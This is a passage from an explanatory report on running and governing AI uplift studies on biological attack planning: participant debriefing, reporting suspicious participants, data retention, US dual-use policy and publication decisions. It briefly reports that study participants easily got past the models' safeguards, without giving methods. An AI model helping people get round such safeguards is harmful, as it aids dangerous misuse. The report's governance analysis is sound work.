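1. **Return of materials.** The participant hands over notes and devices, and the organisers close their access to the model. This protects the participant as well as the public, particularly in Britain, where keeping a page of notes could be an offence.
2. **Welfare check.** Someone who did not run the session asks in private how the participant is, and offers a counsellor who knows roughly what the study involved.
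3. **Explanation.** The organisers describe the purpose and the comparison, and correct any belief that could injure the participant, such as an unsafe laboratory habit picked up from a model. They do not complete or confirm the hazardous answers.
4. **Restated duties.** The participant gets one page listing what they may not discuss, what they may, and with whom. It should include the warning about continuing to search at home.
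5. **A contact for approaches.** If a journalist, recruiter or stranger asks about the tasks, the participant has a name and number to call. The same person can vouch for them to an employer or the police.
6. **Follow-up.** The organisers get in touch after a week or two and again after about three months, and leave a way for the participant to reach them after that.

OpenAI's account of its 2024 experiment describes careful preparation of the participants but no debriefing or later contact. The first five steps would probably take less than an hour, which is little effort compared with the vetting and the secure site.

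The follow-up could also supply the missing evidence on distress. Spence and DeMarco used a ten-question scale that asks about the previous week, so organisers could give it before the study and again at the first follow-up. Both arms of an uplift study do the hazardous tasks, so comparing them can show whether AI affects distress but not whether the tasks do. To test the effect of the tasks, organisers would need a third group doing harmless work that is equally long and dull. Small studies also can't rule out rare harm. If none of 100 participants is badly affected, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, and even with 527 participants it could be about 0.6%. To rule out lower rates, organisers would have to use the same questionnaire and pool their results.

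### A participant who shows alarming interest

Organisers should worry about behaviour that the task doesn't explain. A participant might try to take material out of the room, press staff for the stages they weren't assigned, ask after the session whether an answer would really work, or talk about a real grievance and a real target. Doing well at the task is not a warning sign, because organisers ask people to do well, and neither is dark humour or a violent sentence written in character.

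A review board may not meet for weeks, so it can't handle this as it happens. It should approve a procedure before the study starts and name the people who will carry it out. The person supervising the session would pause the participant's access, without accusing them, and call two people who can decide the same day. One should know about threat assessment and the other should be independent of the company. These two would talk to the participant, who may turn out to be distressed, joking or simply conscientious.

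Removing a participant who raises suspicion and reporting them to the police are separate decisions. Removal does them little harm if the organisers pay them in full, so a reasonable worry is enough to justify it. A police report could have serious consequences for them, and, as with screening, most people who raise suspicion will be harmless. Reporting should therefore require a specific sign of intent, such as a named target, a stated plan or an attempt to get materials. Whoever decides should apply the same standard regardless of nationality or religion, and write down their reasons. If life is in immediate danger, they should call the police first and inform the board afterwards.

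In some places, the law limits these choices. In Britain, section 38B of the Terrorism Act makes it an offence to withhold, without a reasonable excuse, information that one knows or believes might help prevent an act of terrorism. This applies to everyone, including researchers who have promised confidentiality. The United States has no such general duty, although many states require or allow therapists to warn about a patient's threats. American organisers could usually stay silent, but 842(p) would prohibit them from continuing to teach someone they knew to be planning an attack. Whatever organisers decide, they should tell the board promptly, and the board should check whether the remaining participants' tasks need to change before the next session.

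## Who decides what happens to the sensitive outputs?

After a study ends, the organisers still have everything the participants wrote. OpenAI's 2024 experiment would have produced about 500 answers (100 people, five tasks each), and Gupta and colleagues collected several hundred complete attack plans. No US law or policy clearly determines who decides what happens to such material. In practice, the decision mostly falls to whoever ran the study or paid for it.

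### From creation to sharing

Organisers write the tasks and the scoring guide. Participants produce answers, notes, search histories and chat logs, and scorers add marks, comments and detailed results. Laboratory studies also leave physical samples, which biosafety committees already know how to handle.

A single study can leave copies of its data in many systems. In the Cambridge laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues kept attendance, surveys and outcomes in REDCap, a research database, and notebooks and laboratory results in Google Drive. Two monitoring programs recorded how participants used their devices, and an outside company sequenced their DNA samples. Three AI companies supplied the models and may have kept the conversations too. This was reasonable for harmless tasks, but if participants had been writing attack plans, several organisations could have held parts of them. Organisers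 of a hazardous study should list every system that will hold a copy before the first session, so that they don't miss any when they delete the data.

Research teams can also limit access to sensitive material from the start. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the researchers who collected participants' answers had no access to the correct ones, except for two task sets that were already public. This was meant to protect the validity of the results, but it also meant that fewer people could leak the answers. Hong and colleagues gave each participant a secret code for submitting samples, so that scorers could not guess who had used AI. Similar codes would make a stolen attack plan harder to trace to the participant who wrote it.

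Grading makes an answer more dangerous when the scorer marks its errors and notes what the participant should have written, because the answer then becomes a corrected plan. Scorers could avoid this by entering only a number for each criterion and keeping the scoring guide separate from the answers. Comments help when two scorers disagree, so organisers might allow them for disputed answers and delete them once the scorers agree on a mark.

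OpenAI also had an AI model check its experts' scores. An automated grader normally needs both the scoring guide and the answer, so its logs can contain the study's most dangerous combination of material. OpenAI describes how it secured the models that participants used, but not the one that checked the scores.

The obvious precautions for storage are encryption, a computer with no internet connection, a log of who opens each file, and a rule that nobody can open the scoring guide alone. Organisers may overlook the review board's files, which will include the tasks if they were part of the protocol. The Common Rule requires boards to keep their records for at least three years after the research ends, so it would be safer to only describe the tasks in the protocol and show board members the tasks themselves in person.

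People deciding whether to release a model mostly need the study's scores. Engineers who build filters want the conversations in which the model helped most, but attackers would want those too. Other researchers want enough detail to judge whether the tasks were fair. Organisers can give each group only what it needs, and let people read the most hazardous files on the study's own computers instead of sending copies.

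Even average scores can help an attacker if organisers break them down far enough. OpenAI reported uplift separately for each stage of creating a biological threat, and identified the stages at which GPT-4 brought students up to the level of unaided experts. These results help people decide where to add safeguards, but they also show attackers which stages to ask a model about. The risk seems acceptable for a study of one obsolete model with 25 people per group, but a table naming the best current model for each stage would be much harder to justify.

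### Deleting the data or keeping it for audit

Destroying an attack plan once it has been graded is the safest option. The plan may stay useful to an attacker for years, but the reasons for keeping it weaken much sooner, because a measurement of how much one model helps can go out of date within months.

But once the raw material is gone, nobody can check the result. The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* cites the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. If an AI company publishes a reassuring result and then deletes the answers, even for good reasons, outsiders can only take its word for it.

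Rodriguez and colleagues used chat transcripts and notebooks from the Cambridge trial to trace part of the apparent skill barrier to bad advice from the models. They could not have done this if the organisers had destroyed those records on publication. Keeping them carried little risk because the tasks were harmless.

For hazardous answers, an outside expert could re-score a random sample before the organisers delete anything. Suppose the expert checks 50 of 500 answers and finds no serious scoring mistakes. The true rate of serious mistakes is then probably below about 6% (the upper 95% limit is roughly 3 divided by the number checked). One more person would have read 50 hazardous answers, and the organisers could then delete all 500. The check would show whether the scorers had applied the guide correctly, but it would not help someone who later thought of a better question, as Rodriguez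 and colleagues did.

How long to keep each output depends on how dangerous it is and who might need it. The periods in this table are only suggestions.

| Output | Who might need it later | When to delete it |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks and scoring guide | Organisers repeating the study with a newer model | When they stop using the tasks |
| Answers and chat logs from hazardous tasks | Auditors and safeguard engineers | After an outside audit, and within about two years |
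| Scorers' comments | Scorers settling a disagreement | As soon as they agree on a mark |
| Search histories | Researchers studying how people used AI | After the main analysis |
| Scores without names, analysis code | Anyone checking the statistics | Never |
| Record of who saw which type of task | Investigators, after an attack or a leak | After a fixed number of years |

Organisers also have to delete backups, files on scorers' computers and suppliers' logs, and somebody should sign a record of what was destroyed. Paskov and colleagues handled recordings of their interviews with people who run uplift studies similarly, storing them on encrypted systems, limiting access to authorised staff, and deleting them after transcribing and anonymising them. Attack plans are harder to handle because removing the hazardous content would leave very little to analyse.

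The law may limit deletion as well. California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, requires large AI developers to publish safety information. They can redact it for reasons such as public safety, but they must keep the unredacted version for five years. The retention rule covers what a company wrote in its own report, but probably not every participant's answer.

### US dual-use policy in December 2026

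Formal dual-use review in the United States mainly covers research on dangerous organisms. In May 2024 the government published a policy that combined its oversight of dual-use research of concern, which someone could readily misuse to cause serious harm, and of pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, which researchers have made more likely to cause a pandemic.

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning, roughly, research that makes a pathogen more harmful or harder to stop. The order gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy, but they took more than 14 months.

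The replacement is the US government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July. It bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, and for life-sciences research involving countries or organisations of concern. A project that might turn out to be dangerous gain-of-function research can get federal money only after several steps:

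1. The lead researcher assesses the proposal and attests to the result in writing.
2. A committee at the researcher's institution, with at least five members who have relevant scientific expertise, helps to weigh the risks and benefits and to write a plan for reducing the risks.
3. A single national body of officials and experts reviews the project and makes a recommendation.
4. The funding agency decides.

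Researchers or institutions that break the rules can lose their federal life-sciences funding for up to five years.

Agencies had until 18 October to set up the national body and until 17 November to issue guidance to institutions. It is unclear whether they met either deadline. Institutions have until 16 January 2027 to set up their own committees. Projects that officials had already flagged would stay paused until the new requirements were in place, according to *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a July notice from the National Institutes of Health.

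### Plans without a pathogen

The new policy almost certainly doesn't cover a study in which people only write plans. It covers research "with a biological agent" that could both produce one of seven outcomes, such as making the agent spread more easily, and seriously harm society. Attack planning might meet the harm condition, because the policy counts an information hazard as a possible harm, but volunteers who only write plans aren't working with an agent.

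The policy's clause on computational research concerns what researchers propose to do. It applies when a proposal includes plans to create a dangerous agent that researchers have designed on a computer. Participants in an uplift study on planning do write plans to create agents, but the organisers don't propose to carry out those plans, so applying the clause to such a study would stretch it. The policy does not prohibit purely computational research unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern.

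The White House science office will convene a group of agencies to monitor developments where AI meets biology. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) contrasts this with a ban on funding for biological research that uses AI. Because the group's task is to monitor the field, it will not necessarily review any individual uplift study.

Laboratory studies come closer to meeting the policy's definitions because participants handle organisms. But the policy defines biological agents by their capacity to cause harm. The Cambridge trial used bacteria and a virus that don't cause disease, so the policy probably wouldn't cover it either.

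The policy doesn't cover most private companies, because it binds only researchers and institutions that receive federal money for life-sciences research, and the agencies that provide it. A company with a federal biology grant would have to comply. The US government only "strongly encourages" other companies to adopt equivalent procedures if they do the kinds of research the policy lists, and warns that failing to do so may affect their eligibility for federal funding and contracts. This could matter to an AI company that sells to the government, but the listed research doesn't include attack planning. According to the policy, stopping all privately funded gain-of-function research would take new legislation.

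The rules on screening orders for synthetic DNA have a similar gap. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that the executive branch has designed a system for federally funded science, and that Congress would have to extend it to everyone else.

Some microbiologists think the July policy already covers too much. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes a warning from ASM, a professional society for microbiologists, that the broad categories could impede work on infectious disease. The policy may therefore stop a scientist from modifying a virus to study it, while a company can pay hundreds of people to plan an attack without asking any dual-use reviewer.

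NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), which proposes new biosafety rules, describes review boards, animal-research committees and biosafety committees as the three pillars of institutional oversight. None of them normally decides whether a document is too dangerous to keep or publish. Even for research it covers, the July policy mostly leaves publication to journals, which "should consider" setting up their own review procedures.

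Britain and the European Union have no close equivalent of the US policy. In Britain, major research funders ask applicants to consider misuse, and security law regulates places that hold listed pathogens. The EU's dual-use regulation controls exports, not research as such, and the EU's main research programme asks applicants about possible misuse. None of this clearly requires a private company to get an outside review before volunteers write attack plans.

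The EU's AI Act, however, requires developers to evaluate the most capable models, and companies that sign the accompanying code of practice report on their evaluations to the EU's AI Office. This reporting lets a public authority see some of the results, but it is not an ethics review of how companies got them.

### The H5N1 papers

The best-known dispute over publishing hazardous research began in 2011. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had modified H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. NSABB, the US government's biosecurity advisers, reviewed the papers only after the experiments were over. That December, it recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions without the details of the methods.

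The US government hoped to give the full details privately to people who needed them, but nobody had a working system for deciding who qualified. In February 2012 a World Health Organization meeting favoured full publication. The next month, NSABB looked at revised papers and changed its recommendation, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Dutch officials required Fouchier to get an export licence before publishing. The journals published both papers in full that year.

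The dispute shows why organisers shouldn't leave the decision until the end. Private sharing might have been a good compromise, but it was too late to set up a system for it once two finished papers were waiting. Organisers of an uplift study can agree before the first session who will decide on publication and who will keep the unpublished details. They also have an easier problem than the flu researchers did. Some virologists argued that they needed the full flu results to watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses, but hardly anyone outside an uplift study has a good reason to read a participant's attack plan.

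### Advisory boards and researchers who decide for themselves

Active Site, which ran the Cambridge trial, left the decision on publication to its advisory board of outside specialists, who had also advised on the trial's design. Hong and colleagues name ten members. Two of the trial's three funders each had a seat on the board: Sentinel Bio, which makes grants for biosecurity, and the Frontier Model Forum, a safety organisation that leading AI companies set up.

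Hong and colleagues say that the funders had no authority over the trial's design or implementation. But the funders held two of the ten seats on the board, which had authority over publication. Two members could not outvote the other eight, but the paper does not give the voting rule, and if the board had to be unanimous, either could have blocked publication. The Forum also had a direct interest in the result, because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI belong to it and participants used their models. A board member who disliked a result for commercial reasons could cite safety as a reason not to publish it, and the others might not be able to tell.

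The trial's main result was fairly reassuring for AI companies, so it is little evidence of how the board would have treated an alarming one. The trial would have been hard to suppress quietly because people at many other organisations had helped with it. The organisers registered their analysis plan before learning who had used AI, and later released the plan and the code, which made it harder to adjust the analysis to suit a funder.

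The board seems to have been a serious check on information hazards, but a weak one on conflicts of interest. Funders' representatives could easily give their advice and leave before the decision. The July 2026 policy requires institutional committees to have no members with a conflict of interest in the research they review, and Active Site's board would probably not meet that requirement.

Zhang and colleagues mention no outside board and seem to have made the decision themselves, appealing to a principle of "informed openness". Their argument that secrecy would slow work on safeguards is a good reason to tell governments and AI developers, but they could have done that privately. Publishing to everyone needs a further reason. Two plausible ones here are that officials can easily ignore a private warning and that other researchers can't check a result they haven't seen.

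Leaving out operational detail was sensible, but it doesn't remove all the risk. The figure for how many participants easily got past the models' safeguards contains no instructions, yet it could encourage someone to try. It is also one of the most important findings for anyone responsible for those safeguards. Publishing it was probably right, but someone with no stake in the paper should also have considered whether to publish it.

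OpenAI withheld its task list and scoring guide but explained some of the scoring rules. Under one rule, participants who missed an early step got no accuracy points for more advanced steps in that section, because the early failure would have prevented them from succeeding. This rule could greatly affect scores, and publishing it doesn't help an attacker. OpenAI also published one real example task. That seems less wise, because a harmless invented task would have shown the format equally well. Readers still have to trust that the other tasks were fair.

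### Letting outsiders check without publishing everything

Companies can withhold information to protect the public from attackers or themselves from embarrassment, and outsiders usually can't tell why a particular detail was redacted. *STREAM (ChemBio)* suggests that developers leave sensitive details out of their public reports, share those details with an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that party in the public report.

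Most of the questions on the *STREAM (ChemBio)* checklist are safe to answer in public, such as how many items a test had, how well the graders agreed, and which of the model's safeguards were on. The checklist also calls for an example item and response, which is more dangerous to publish and a good case for showing the material only to the third party. The main checklist is for automated tests, so an uplift study would need to add questions about ethics review and what happens to participants' answers.

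The value of a third party's statement is also limited by the access the reviewers had. "We have reviewed this evaluation" could mean that somebody spent an hour reading a summary. A more useful statement would specify which files the reviewers saw, whether they re-scored any answers, who paid them, and whether the company could edit what they wrote.

One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed wanted advisory boards to review information hazards. A study of bioterrorism tasks, for example, would have national-security advisers on its board. Paskov and colleagues pair this with tiered access, which gives different audiences different amounts of detail. The public might see the design and average scores, vetted researchers the tasks, and a government institute the answers. Tiered access is much better than having to publish everything or nothing, but someone still has to decide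 who belongs in which tier, and a developer with that power could keep its critics in the lowest one.

Another practitioner suggested that researchers use a contract to protect their right to publish. Paskov and colleagues point out that researchers' ability to get such a contract depends on how much they rely on the developer. A university team that needs an unreleased model with its safeguards off can't easily insist on publishing an unwelcome result.

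Vaccaro and colleagues want national AI safety institutes to run a preregistration system. Organisers would record their plans in an access-controlled repository, and independent reviewers would assess the methods before anyone collects data. Auditors could then compare the published analysis with the original plan, even after the organisers had deleted the answers. If the institutes also publicly listed each study's date and organiser, people could see which studies were never published.

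The proposed review covers methods, not ethics, so a statistically excellent study that asked hundreds of unvetted people for complete attack plans could pass. The institutes could fix this by adding a dual-use reviewer and requiring a deletion plan. They would also need outside reviewers for their own work, since UK AISI itself runs and commissions uplift studies. Companies could decline to register unless a law or government contract required them to.

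A central repository of hazardous tasks and scoring guides would also attract thieves. Organisers could instead keep the files and register only a cryptographic fingerprint of each one, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. An inspector could later recompute the code from the organisers' copy to confirm that the file had not changed. Hong and colleagues used a related idea when they assigned participants to groups using random numbers drawn from a public government source at times registered in advance, so that others could check for tampering. The fingerprints would reveal nothing about the tasks, but reviewers would still have to visit the organisers to read the tasks before the study began.
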